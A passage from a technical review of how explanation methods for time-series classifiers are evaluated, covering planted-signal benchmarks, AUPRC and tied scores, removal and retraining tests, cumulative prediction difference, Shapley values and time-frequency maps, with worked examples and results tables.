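| Map | Only the change counts | Every step counts |
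|---|---|---|
| Marks the change only | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Marks the active channel at every step | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The published AUPRC values show the same kind of reversal.

| Method | Change only, Tonekaboni and colleagues | Change only, Leung and colleagues | Every step, Crabbé and van der Schaar |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.171 | 0.230 | 0.70 or less |
| Integrated gradients | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.79 |
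| Dynamask | not tested | 0.278 | 0.85 |

Integrated gradients moves from near chance to second place. FIT, the best method in the first column, has an AUP of 0.44 in Crabbé and van der Schaar's test, while Dynamask has 0.88. Only RETAIN, a classifier whose built-in attention weights serve as importance scores, has a lower AUP than FIT, at 0.42. The AUPRC values themselves are not comparable between the two definitions because the share of correct observations differs so much. The data may also differ slightly.

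Dynamask's lead under its own definition is smaller than its lead in AUP would imply. Integrated gradients had an AUP of 0.56, but its AUPRC was only 0.06 below Dynamask's, and its AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.93 for Dynamask. Much of the AUP gap comes from how each method's scores are distributed. After rescaling, integrated gradients gave 87 per cent of observations a score above 0.5, while Dynamask did so for 32 per cent, close to the third that are truly salient. Crabbé and van der Schaar made the search for the mask's size somewhat easier by trying only fractions between 0.15 and 0.35, a range that includes the true fraction.

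The first definition suits someone asking why a prediction has just changed, which is also what FIT measures. The second suits someone asking what the current prediction is based on. Neither quite describes what a good classifier does in State, because it infers the hidden state partly from the channel that does not set the label.

An ideal classifier that sees one time step and considers both states equally likely gives label 1 a probability of 0.83 when the three channels have their average values for the first state (0.1, 1.6 and 0.5). If the third channel changes from 0.5 to −1.5, its average in the other state, the probability falls to 0.51 because the observations no longer clearly indicate the state. Both definitions treat that third observation as irrelevant. A classifier with a memory of earlier steps would depend less on this observation and more on those steps. An explainer that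 correctly identifies either dependence is penalised under both definitions.

### How tied scores inflate the area

Most explainers give nearly every observation a different score, but Dynamask pushes its scores towards 0 and 1, so many observations tie. Leung and colleagues found that these ties make Dynamask's AUPRC depend heavily on how one draws the curve.

Each threshold gives one point on the precision–recall curve, which by convention starts at a precision of 1 and a recall of 0. If many observations share the top score, the first threshold flags all of them, and the next point may lie at high recall and low precision. The trapezoid rule joins the two points with a straight line and counts the area underneath, although no threshold achieves the values between them. *Average precision* avoids this by multiplying each increase in recall by the precision reached at that threshold.

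Suppose that only one observation out of 20 is important.

| Map | Trapezoid rule | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct scores, important observation second | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Ten observations tied at 1, including the important one | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| All 20 observations tied | 0.525 | 0.05 |

The last map contains no information, but the trapezoid rule gives it an area of (1 + 1/20)/2 = 0.525, more than twice that of the first map.

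Tied scores distort AUPRC when it is computed with interpolation. Without interpolation, Dynamask's AUPRC on State under the change-only definition drops from 0.278 to 0.038, while FIT's drops only from 0.230 to 0.194. Ties distort average ranks in the same way. Dynamask's important observations had an average rank of 80 out of 600 when every tied observation received the best rank in its group, but 180 when each received the group's average, well behind FIT's 116.

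The same formula probably explains an odd result on Spike, where Dynamask's AUPRC was 0.503 although the true spike always had the best rank. When k observations tie for the top score, the formula gives (1 + 1/k) / 2, which equals 0.503 when k is about 170. If so, roughly 170 of the 240 observations tied for the top score, and the mask's average precision would be about 0.006.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also used the trapezoid rule, so their 0.85 may be too high. The effect should be milder when a third of the observations are truly important. In that case, a strictly binary map that flagged a third of the series and was right about 80 per cent of those observations would score 0.83 with the trapezoid rule and 0.71 without it. Dynamask's masks are not strictly binary, so its score would probably drop less. But its lead over integrated gradients is only 0.06, and I would want average precision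 for both methods before relying on that lead.

### Real data with an assumed answer

Some tests use real recordings and take the correct explanation from experts. In TimeX's electrocardiogram test, for example, the correct explanation is the QRS complex. The complex takes up only about a tenth of a one-second recording, so a random ranking would score roughly 0.1.

Cardiologists rely on the QRS complex to diagnose bundle branch block, but the condition usually also alters the wave that follows. A classifier could learn to use that wave instead, and an accurate attribution map would then score badly when compared with the QRS complex. To check whether this is possible, an analyst could replace every QRS complex with a straight line and train a new classifier. If it still separates the classes well, the rest of the recording contains enough information for a diagnosis, so a classifier need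 not rely on the QRS complex.

A second check is to score a map made without the classifier, such as one that marks the steepest parts of each recording. If this map scores well, the test mainly measures how well a method finds spikes. The TimeX++ version trained without the classifier's output still found most QRS complexes, which suggests that this is what the test measures.

### What independent benchmarks found

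Ismail and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison for multivariate series. They combined ten arrangements of the signal with seven kinds of background to make 70 datasets, each with 50 channels and 50 time steps. They tested ten explainers, including integrated gradients, occlusion and sampled Shapley values, on four types of neural network.

The type of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of explainer did, and many results were close to those of a random ranking. The explainers usually found the right time steps but marked nearly every channel at those steps. The attribution maps were much clearer when the network received the same data as a single channel or as an image.

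Ismail and colleagues proposed a remedy, temporal saliency rescaling. It blanks out each whole time step in turn and measures how much the attribution map changes. At the steps where the map changes most, it repeats this for each channel, then multiplies the time-step and channel results to get the final score. For one convolutional network, this raised the AUPRC of plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399 with a fixed block and from 0.225 to 0.335 with a moving one.

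In *XTSC-Bench*, Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023) used the same procedure for 60 single-channel and 60 multichannel datasets. They kept only classifiers with an accuracy above 90 per cent and measured agreement with the planted signal in two ways. *Relevance rank accuracy* is the share of the k top-ranked observations that are important, where k is the number of important observations. *Relevance mass accuracy* is the share of the total score that falls on important observations. If two important observations score 0.3 and 0.2 and eight others score 0.1 each, the rank accuracy is 1 but the mass accuracy is 0.38.

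No explainer was clearly best, and all of them matched the planted signal less well on multichannel data. Mass accuracy was lower than rank accuracy on average, so the maps ranked important observations highly but gave much of their total score to other observations. Rescaling did not consistently improve accuracy. Rank accuracy was slightly higher without it, and its effect on mass accuracy varied by method.

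Baer and colleagues show how much an explainer's rank relative to other explainers can depend on the classifier. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on eight single-channel tasks. In one task, the classes differ in whether a sine wave lasts 30 or 60 steps, and both networks were at least 99.7 per cent accurate. The AUPRC values are averaged over the two classes and rescaled so that a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

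| Explainer | ResNet | InceptionTime |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Plain gradients | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Integrated gradients ranks last for one network and first for the other, perhaps partly because the networks solve the task differently. A network can recognise the shorter wave by checking where it stops, which involves time steps outside the planted window. Similarly, Baer and colleagues suggest that a network may respond to the edges of a raised stretch and ignore the middle.

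The class with the longer or stronger signal had the higher AUPRC in seven of the eight tasks, so an average over classes can hide poor maps for one of them. The highest score in the study, 0.75, came from plain gradients on a network that was only 72 per cent accurate, which shows that good agreement with the window did not require a good classifier. AUPRC correlated weakly with the results of removal tests, with coefficients between −0.18 and 0.29.

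Newer studies often reuse older data. *TimeSliver* (2026) takes its four synthetic datasets from the TimeX paper and a 2023 evaluation by Turbé and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It compares twelve methods, including TimeX++, but it is not a neutral benchmark because it also proposes its own method.

The rankings differ across the three benchmarks, and two of the benchmarks found no consistent ranking even within their own results. The benchmarks agree more on what makes attribution hard. In both multichannel benchmarks, explainers performed poorly when they had to identify the right channels as well as the right times. None of the three tested FIT, WinIT, Dynamask or TimeX, and the planted-signal results for those methods come almost entirely from papers that propose one of them or a competing method.

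## Testing an attribution by removing what it ranks highest

Real recordings rarely come with a known explanation, so researchers usually test an attribution map on the classifier. They replace the observations that the map ranks highest, run the classifier again and measure how much its output or accuracy changes. They treat a larger change as evidence of a better map.

A removal test repeats the operation that produced the attribution map. Occlusion scores an observation by replacing it, and the test replaces it again to check the score. A method therefore has an advantage when it uses the same replacement value as the test, even if that value is a poor choice.

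Suppose a classifier computes a patient's risk as 0.3 + 0.2 · lactate + 0.1 · heart rate, using current values in standardised units. Lactate and heart rate are both 2, so the risk is 0.9. An hour ago, lactate was also 2, but heart rate was 0.5.

| Replacement | Fall in risk, lactate removed | Fall in risk, heart rate removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Last value carried forward | 0 | 0.15 |

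Occlusion ranks lactate first when it replaces values with zeros, and heart rate first when it replaces them with the last value. Each ranking passes a removal test that uses the same replacement and fails one that uses the other.

Schlegel and Keim (2023) compared seven attribution methods under 16 replacement strategies in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*. One of their datasets was FordA, which has 3,601 sensor recordings in two classes. When the test replaced values with zeros, as occlusion itself usually does, occlusion came first, changing the predicted class of 2,029 recordings. The other six methods changed between 1,743 and 1,746. When the test replaced whole stretches with abnormally low values, saliency, a gradient method, came first with 2,088, and occlusion came last with 1,639.

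Occlusion can do badly even with a matching replacement, since it came last with zeros on the similar FordB dataset. The exact counts also deserve little weight, because Schlegel and Keim ran the test on the networks' training data. The FordB network was 99 per cent accurate on those data but only 70 per cent on new recordings.

### A fall in accuracy or a change in the output

A fall in accuracy or AUC depends on the true labels, whereas a change in the output depends only on the classifier, so the two measures can rate the same map differently. Suppose a patient survived, but the classifier predicted a 0.9 risk of death because of one misleading reading. A map that ranks this reading first correctly identifies what drove the prediction. Replacing the reading lowers the predicted risk to 0.2, which changes the output a lot but also makes the prediction more accurate. A test based on AUC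 would therefore treat this replacement as evidence against the map.

AUC can also miss a change completely. It depends only on how the classifier ranks patients, so halving every patient's risk leaves it unchanged.

Jang and colleagues object to accuracy-based tests, arguing that using labels shifts the explanation from the model to the data. A fall in accuracy is still useful for finding which measurements a hospital needs for good predictions, but the change in output is the better measure for explaining why an alarm went off.

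### Three masking strategies

Serial dependence makes it hard to remove the information in a single reading, because neighbouring readings contain nearly the same information. *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (2020) adds that altering single time points cannot show whether a classifier has learned dependencies over time, and it also tests replacing whole intervals.

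Leung and colleagues compare three ways of deciding how much to replace after an attribution map flags an observation. Masking here means carrying forward the channel's last value before the flag.

- **END** masks the flagged observation and everything after it in that channel. Tonekaboni and colleagues used this strategy for FIT.
- **STD** masks from the flagged observation until the channel has moved by more than a set number of standard deviations from the flagged value. Leung and colleagues set this number to 1.
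- **STD-BAL** applies STD to one flagged observation after another, in order of importance, until the total number of masked observations reaches a fixed limit.

Suppose the heart rate is 96 at hour 9, then 100, 103, 98, 106 and 115 over the next five hours, with a standard deviation of 10. If the map marks hour 10, END sets all 39 readings from hour 10 to hour 48 to 96. STD changes only the four readings from hour 10 to hour 13, because the 115 at hour 14 is more than 10 away from the 100 at hour 10.

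END favours maps that flag early observations. Each MIMIC-III record has 28 channels over 48 hours, or 1,344 observations. A map that flags hour 2 in every channel uses 28 flags, but END masks 1,316 observations. A map that flags the last two hours of 25 channels uses 50 flags, and END masks only those 50.

STD reduces this advantage, and STD-BAL masks the same number of observations for every method. Leung and colleagues point out that masking equal numbers can also be unfair, because it removes a smaller share of any information that is spread over many time steps. They recommend using all three strategies.

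### WinIT's results on MIMIC-III

Leung and colleagues' main results use END. The table gives the fall in AUC and the average absolute change in the predicted risk. "Top 5%" means the highest 5% of scores across all patients, and "top 50" means the 50 highest scores within each patient's record.

| Method | AUC drop, top 5% | Output change, top 5% | Output change, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 0.098 | 0.080 | 0.079 |
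| Dynamask | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.076 |
| FIT | 0.066 | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| Occlusion | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.057 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| GradSHAP | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.027 |

WinIT leads Dynamask by 44 per cent in AUC drop but by less than 20 per cent in output change. In the last column its lead is 0.003, within the margins of error of 0.004. WinIT's advantage is therefore clearest in AUC drop, the measure that depends on the true labels.

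The END test also resembles WinIT's calculation. Both replace a channel from a given step onwards, but WinIT uses forecasts and END uses the last value.

WinIT ranked first under all three strategies, and the general pattern held for three other network designs. The order of the other methods varied more. Gradient methods were far behind under END, but their rank relative to occlusion, augmented occlusion and FIT changed under STD and STD-BAL. Integrated gradients flags mostly recent readings, for which END masks very little. Leung and colleagues attribute this focus on recent readings to vanishing gradients, which shrink as they pass back through time in a recurrent network. But Enguehard found that masking the last 12 hours reversed every prediction of death in his test, so the recent readings may in fact matter most. END would then be penalising integrated gradients for identifying them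 correctly.

### When two removals cancel

Most removal tests replace all the top observations at once and compare the output before and after. Jang and colleagues show that this can hide large effects. Suppose removing one observation takes the output from 0.6 to 0.3, and then removing a second returns it to 0.6. A test that removes both at once would measure no change, even though both observations affect the output.

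Their remedy is *cumulative prediction difference*, or CPD. It removes observations one at a time, starting with the largest absolute score, and adds up the change at every step:

CPD = Σ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁,

where k runs from 0 to K − 1, xₖ is the series after k removals, F gives the class probabilities, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over the classes. In the example, each removal changes both class probabilities by 0.3, which adds 0.6. CPD is therefore 1.2.

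*Cumulative prediction preservation*, or CPP, uses the same formula but removes the observations with the smallest absolute scores first. A good map has a high CPD and a low CPP.

The next table shows results for MIMIC-III mortality, with removed observations replaced by zeros. The middle columns give the share of patients whose predicted class stays the same after a joint removal, so lower is better there. "Signed" integrated gradients ranks the observations that support the prediction first, while "unsigned" ranks observations by absolute score.

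| Method | Class unchanged, 10% removed | Class unchanged, 20% removed | CPD, 50 removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0.366 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 97.4% | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 85.5% | not given | 0.248 |
| ExtrMask | 93.0% | 93.2% | 0.204 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 98.7% | 0.027 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 92.1% | 0.013 |

ExtrMask beats unsigned integrated gradients in both joint tests but loses on CPD. ContraLSP does the same only when 20 per cent is removed, and TimeX++ does worse than unsigned integrated gradients on every measure. Signed integrated gradients beats every other method in the 10 per cent joint test simply because the observations it removes all push the prediction in the same direction.

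According to Jang and colleagues, the mask methods tend to give zero importance to observations that oppose the prediction. The CPP test then removes these observations first, which changes the output. Whether the zero scores are a fault depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who wants to know only which readings support an alarm may not want a list that includes the readings against it, and a joint test with signed scores is reasonable for that purpose.

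The reversal also affects WinIT, which came first in its own paper's test but has a CPD of only 0.020 here, between FIT (0.015) and Dynamask (0.052). Integrated gradients, which came last in the WinIT paper, scores about 17 times as high as WinIT. The two papers use different replacement values, masking strategies and ways of adding up changes, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the reversal.

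The replacement value probably explains part of integrated gradients' lead. With its usual all-zero baseline, integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any observation that is already zero, so it avoids selecting observations that replacement with zero would leave unchanged. WinIT and FIT have no such safeguard. When Jang and colleagues replaced values with averages instead, the CPD of integrated gradients halved to 0.172. But the match between baseline and replacement cannot explain the whole lead, because integrated gradients also stayed ahead of ExtrMask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ in a test that replaced 10 per cent of the observations with averages.

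### TIMING

TIMING is Jang and colleagues' own modification of integrated gradients. The ordinary version scales all values up from zero together, so it doesn't measure the effect of breaking a temporal pattern, and the scaled-down series may be out of distribution.

TIMING instead picks random segments of single channels at each point on the path and holds them at their real values while it scales the rest. For each observation, it averages the gradients from the points where that observation was scaled. The standard setting uses 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours. The scores need not add up to the difference between the two outputs, as they do in integrated gradients.

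TIMING's gain over integrated gradients on MIMIC-III is small. Holding random single observations at their real values raised CPD from 0.342 to at most 0.354, and holding segments raised it to 0.366, with standard errors of about 0.02. With averages as the replacement, TIMING scored 0.177 and integrated gradients 0.172. The gain was much larger on Boiler, where, with zeros as the replacement, TIMING scored 1.578 and integrated gradients 0.752.

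### What the cumulative measure rewards

CPD measures the length of the path the output takes, so a removal order that makes the output oscillate can score higher. Suppose the classifier sums evidence and converts the total to a probability with 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). Two observations contribute +3 each and two contribute −3 each, so the probability starts at 0.5. All four have the same absolute score, so their order of removal is arbitrary.

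| Order of removal | Probability after each removal | CPD |
|---|---|---|
| +3, +3, −3, −3 | 0.047, 0.002, 0.047, 0.5 | 1.99 |
| +3, −3, +3, −3 | 0.047, 0.5, 0.047, 0.5 | 3.62 |

The second order nearly doubles CPD, although the map and the removed observations are the same. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating between positive and negative observations can inflate the measure, and they say methods should not use the signs to manipulate the order. A method that follows this rule can still produce such an order by chance.

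Cumulative prediction difference (CPD) also runs the classifier on altered inputs. Setting scattered readings in a smooth series to zero creates a new jump with almost every removal. If these jumps make the classifier's output change erratically, CPD adds up all the changes, whereas a test that removes the readings together records only the final difference. A higher CPD may therefore partly reflect how efficiently a method disturbs the classifier.

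On synthetic data, the maps closest to the known answer do not reliably get the highest CPD. ExtrMask had the highest AUP on Switch-Feature, 0.978, but its CPD of 0.174 was below occlusion's 0.191. TIMING had the highest CPD, 0.208, with an AUP of 0.926 and a much lower AUR than ExtrMask. Jang and colleagues reply that a classifier need not use the observations that generated the label. This is a fair objection to the known answer, but it does not show that CPD ranks the maps correctly.

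### Results that depend on the class and the replacement

If a replacement value looks typical of one class, removal can barely lower that class's probability, however good the attribution map is. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019) noted an early form of this problem, in which a zero can itself indicate an anomaly.

Schlegel and Keim's FordA results may be an extreme case. Their test removed observations from each series until the prediction changed or about three-quarters of the series was gone. For six attribution methods, this changed between 1,743 and 1,746 predictions with each of the nine replacements that altered single time points. The simplest explanation is that heavy removal pushed nearly every series into the same class. The final count would then be roughly the number of series that began in the other class, and would reveal almost nothing about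 the six methods.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) studied this effect on four single-channel datasets in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*. They used the *degradation score*, which compares removing the highest-ranked observations with removing the same number of the lowest-ranked ones. If the predicted class has a probability of 0.4 after the highest-ranked observations are removed and 0.8 after the lowest-ranked ones are removed, that step contributes 0.4. The score is the average over all steps, and it is negative when removing the lowest-ranked observations reduces the probability more on average. *NVExplain* (2026), a method for explaining forecasts, uses a similar comparison.

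On FordA, occlusion maps for one of the networks had an average degradation score of 0.205 with zeros as the replacement. To expose differences between classes, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty:

adjusted score = average score − ½ · |score for class 1 − score for class 0|.

With equally many series in each class, the adjusted score equals the lower of the two class scores. For these maps, the adjusted score was −0.001 and the average was 0.205, so one class scored about 0.41 and the other about zero. By this test, the maps were useful for only one class, which the average alone doesn't show.

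The choice of replacement values can also reverse the test's result. On Wafer, a dataset for detecting manufacturing faults, the same occlusion maps for one network had a degradation score of 0.329 when local averages replaced the removed values and −0.164 when random noise did.

Baer and colleagues also computed degradation scores in their experiments with planted signals. In six of the eight tasks, the class with the shorter or weaker signal had the better score, although the other class usually had the more accurate maps. The plain-gradient maps with the study's highest AUPRC had a degradation score of −0.19 with noise and 0.12 with zeros.

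### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed retraining the classifier on altered inputs, so that its training data includes the kind of input used in the test. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps.

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test example.
2. Replace the same share of top-ranked inputs in every example with the channel mean.
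3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training data.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test data, and compare the result with a random ranking.

An experiment on photographs shows why retraining can matter. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels reduced the original network's accuracy from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent, but a network trained on such images reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the fall therefore occurred because the inputs were unfamiliar to the original network, not because information about the label was lost.

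*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also describes the reverse test, keep and retrain, which keeps only the top-ranked inputs and checks whether a new model can still learn from them. This is closer to testing whether those inputs are sufficient, while ROAR is closer to testing whether they are necessary.

Both tests examine a new network, not the one the map is supposed to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but their own demonstration shows how serious it can be. They generated 16 inputs, of which only four contained information about the label, and ranked the other twelve first. Removing the twelve quickly damaged the original linear model but did not affect a retrained one. Hooker and colleagues conclude that retraining correctly exposes the bad ranking. In their formula, however, all 16 inputs share a large noise term, and a linear model can use the twelve "uninformative"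 ones to subtract it, so the original model probably did depend on them. If so, the test without retraining correctly showed that the model used the twelve inputs, even though ROAR correctly showed that the label information was in the other four.

Serial dependence makes this problem worse. In the autoregressive example from earlier, the classifier uses only the current value, 2.1. If ROAR removes it, a new network can learn to use the previous value, 2.0, and lose little accuracy, so a correct attribution map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing several removal levels, because accuracy may not fall until all the redundant values are removed.

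The positions of the replaced values can also reveal the label to the new network, just as a mask can reveal it to TimeX's copy. For example, if a map marks late hours for patients who die and early hours for those who survive, the new network's accuracy stays high, which again counts against the map.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another bias in tests on photographs. Blurring an attribution map uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the classifier, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The cause seems to be the shape of the removed area. On a bird dataset, a retrained network was 71 per cent accurate with a random half of the pixels removed, but 28 per cent accurate with one random block of the same size removed. The same bias probably exists in time series, where it would favour methods that mark continuous stretches,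 such as TimeX, over methods that mark isolated points.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Comparing seven methods at five removal levels, with five repeats each, requires 175 training runs per dataset. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) presents ROAD, which avoids retraining by filling in the removed pixels more carefully. Song and colleagues found that ROAD also gave blurred maps better scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

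### A testing procedure

An analyst with a trained classifier and several candidate methods could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose the measure.** To explain the classifier, record the change in its output probabilities. Use accuracy or AUC only when the question is which observations help to predict the true label.
2. **Choose at least two replacements.** Include one that none of the candidate methods uses. For example, test occlusion with zeros against a conditional generator or values from other series as well as against zeros.
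3. **Add rankings that ignore the classifier.** Use a random ranking, a ranking by recency and a ranking by distance from the replacement value. A method that cannot beat all three has not shown that its map depends on what the classifier learned.
4. **Remove single observations and whole segments.** Report how many values the test altered as well as how many the map flagged.
5. **Remove from both ends of the ranking.** Record the output after every removal, then report the net change and CPD for the top-ranked observations and CPP for the bottom-ranked ones. A high CPD with almost no net change means that effects cancelled or that the output oscillated, and a plot of the individual steps can help to tell which.
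6. **Separate the results by predicted class.** If one class hardly responds to any ranking, try another replacement before comparing methods on that class.
7. **Retrain only for a question about the data.** ROAR can show whether the marked observations contain label information that the rest of the series lacks. Compare each map with random segments of similar length, so that continuous maps gain no advantage from their shape.
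8. **Repeat the test with several trained classifiers.** If two methods change places when the replacement, the masking strategy or the training run changes, report them as unranked.

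## When removal gives a misleading answer

An attribution map can pass careful removal tests and still mislead its reader. Sometimes one score per observation cannot express what the classifier does, for instance when it responds to a rhythm or to either of two events. In other cases, the generator models the series poorly, or the reader mistakes a fact about the classifier for a fact about the patient.

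### Two spikes in one channel

A channel spikes at steps 4 and 6, and a classifier makes a prediction at step 7. Under one rule either spike is enough, and under the other the classifier needs both. It outputs 0.9 when the spikes satisfy its rule and 0.1 otherwise. Removing a spike replaces it with an ordinary value. In each pair of scores, the first is for step 4 and the second is for step 6.

| Method | Either spike is enough | The classifier needs both |
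|---|---|---|
| Removing one spike at a time | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| WinIT's credits for this prediction | 0.8 and 0 | 0 and 0.8 |
| Smallest mask that preserves the output | keeps one, arbitrarily | keeps both |
| Smallest mask whose deletion changes the output | marks both | marks one, arbitrarily |
| Shapley values | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

WinIT's row follows from its chronological removals, which credit the earlier of two duplicates but the later of two events that are both needed.

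Every row is arithmetically correct. The mistake is to read a zero as "the classifier does not use this".

The same classifier can produce the results in both columns. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) analyze this for simple logical rules in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*. For example, the alarm that needs both a fever and a fast pulse stays silent if either reading is normal. When both are normal and one is occluded, the other still keeps the alarm silent, so occlusion gives each reading a score of zero. An analyst therefore has to check for redundancy in each prediction, rather than once per classifier.

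When a series contains redundant evidence, the occlusion map is often nearly blank even though the prediction is confident. A sparse mask instead marks one copy of a repeated pattern and skips the others. *TimeX++* reports that Dynamask often found only one or two of the recurring spikes in FreqShapes, and counts this as a failure. But two neighbouring spikes are enough to show the interval between them, so a mask that only has to preserve the output may not need to include the rest.

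One can check by removing both spikes together and comparing the result with the sum of the separate effects. The joint effect is 0.8 under either rule. If the separate effects add up to 0, the spikes duplicate each other, and if they add up to 1.6, the classifier needs both. Checking every pair among 1,488 observations would take 1.1 million runs, but 30 segments have only 435 pairs.

### What Shapley values fix and what they cost

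Shapley values average each spike's contribution over the two orders in which the spikes can be restored. If either spike is enough, restoring the first raises the output by 0.8 and restoring the second adds nothing. If the classifier needs both, the output rises by 0.8 only when the second is restored. Each spike comes first in one of the two orders, so each scores 0.4 under both rules. This avoids giving both spikes zero credit or giving all the credit to an arbitrary one, but it produces the same attribution map for both rules.

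Schwenke and Atzmueller trace this loss to squeezing interactions into one score per input, and recommend scores for pairs. For two spikes, the interaction is

f(both) − f(step 4 only) − f(step 6 only) + f(neither).

The interaction between the two spikes is −0.8 if either spike is enough and +0.8 if the classifier needs both. Scores for individual spikes can fail badly if the classifier responds to exactly one spike, so that two spikes leave its output at 0.1. Restoring one spike raises the output by 0.8, and then restoring the other lowers it by 0.8, so both Shapley values are zero even though removing either spike would change the prediction. The interaction in this case is −1.6.

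Schwenke and Atzmueller test such rules with inputs that never affect the label. These inputs should score lower than any input the classifier needs. None of the 12 attribution methods in their earlier experiments met this standard in every scenario. Their newer study covers 14 methods, including integrated gradients and an approximation of Shapley values, but not FIT, WinIT or Dynamask.

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every combination of kept and removed inputs, which is 2ᴺ combinations for N inputs. For 1,488 observations, that number has 448 digits. *C-SHAP for time series* (2025) instead computes exact values for a few high-level concepts and takes the replacements from 100 background series. Ten concepts would take 2¹⁰ × 100 = 102,400 runs.

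Sampling random orders takes less computation than using every order, but the scores are noisy. In the two-spike example, each order gives a spike either 0 or 0.8, so the standard error of its average score is 0.13 after ten orders and 0.04 after a hundred. Two observations with similar true scores could easily swap ranks between runs.

Another shortcut is to score large blocks first. *A novel application of Shapley values for large multidimensional time-series data* (2024) does this to explain a network that classifies peaks in DNA profiles. The method scores a few blocks, splits the two highest and repeats, which takes about one second for each point an analyst wants to examine. However, a block containing strong evidence both for and against the class may score near zero, and the search then discards it without scoring its parts.

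### Signals without a position in time

Suppose a series is a sine wave with ten equal cycles, and a classifier responds when the strength of that frequency over the whole series is more than half its value in the original series. Flattening any one cycle leaves nine-tenths of the strength, so the classifier still responds. Occluding one cycle at a time therefore gives every time step an importance score of zero. A sparse mask needs to keep only six cycles to preserve the response, and any six will do. Filtering out the frequency stops the response.

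Real recordings are also difficult because several signals overlap at every moment. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) gives the example of estimating heart rate from an optical pulse sensor. Every time point mixes the heartbeat with interference, so a map over time cannot show which of the two the model used.

A map over time can also look convincing but mislead when the classifier relies on frequencies. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that removing a spike weakens many frequencies at once. If the classifier relies on one of them, the spike scores highly even though the classifier does not detect spikes. Their comparison of classifiers suggests that this problem is hard to see by looking at the map. A model that uses only frequencies and one that uses only intervals of time produced time maps with a median correlation of 0.56, one of the two highest among the pairs compared.

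A slope depends on at least two readings, but masking may credit only one. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever a channel rises by more than 2 between readings, and the readings are 5 and 8. Setting the first to zero increases the rise to 8, so the alarm still sounds. Setting the second to zero stops the alarm, so the map credits only the second reading.

Missing events are even harder to handle because there is nothing to remove. Mujkanovic and colleagues explain a classifier for the GunPoint hand-movement data that recognises a drawn gun mostly because the signal does not dip as the actor's arm comes down. Replacing that flat stretch with another flat one would change nothing.

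| What the classifier uses | What a removal map tends to show | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A frequency | Weak scores everywhere, or a few arbitrary cycles | Shift the series in time, then filter out the frequency |
| A slope | One end of the rise | Add the same amount to both ends |
| The order of two events | Both events, and the same map for the reverse order | Swap the events |
| The absence of an event | Little or nothing | Insert the event from a series of another class |

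Cutting and pasting can create artificial edges. A control edit, such as inserting an ordinary segment in the same place, shows how much of the change in the classifier's output comes from the edges.

### Removing frequencies instead of moments

Time-frequency methods change what the analyst removes. A short-time Fourier transform cuts the series into short windows and measures the strength of each frequency in each window. This gives a grid with time on one axis and frequency on the other. The analyst blanks out cells, converts the grid back into a series and runs the original classifier on it.

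*FreqRISE* (2024) scores a cell by the average class probability over random masks that keep it:

score(cell) = E[ f(masked series) | the cell is kept ].

*FLEXtime* (2024) objects that this sampling is inefficient and that setting frequency components to zero may create artefacts. It learns a mask over frequency bands instead, much as Dynamask learns one over time steps. Each band gets one score for the whole recording, so the map no longer shows when that band mattered.

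*Time is Not Enough* (Chung, Jo and colleagues, 2024) presents SpectralX, which lets the analyst use any perturbation method on a time-frequency grid. The paper's synthetic data show why this can help. One class has a slow oscillation at the start and a fast one at the end, and another class has the reverse, so the same moments matter in both. The paper also compares time maps with time-frequency maps on nine real datasets. "Fall" is the average drop in class probability after removing the top-ranked feature, and "stability" is the share of the top eight features that stay the same after adding noise.

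| Method | Fall, time | Fall, time-frequency | Stability, time | Stability, time-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.139 | 0.146 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.131 | 0.128 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Chung and colleagues' combined method | 0.147 | 0.154 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The differences in the fall are much smaller than the standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.08. Chung and colleagues reasonably argue that blanking a stretch of time alters much more of the signal than blanking one frequency within it, so an equal fall favours the time-frequency map. The gain in stability is larger, but they added noise to the series for the time maps and to the frequency strengths for the others, so the two figures come from different tests.

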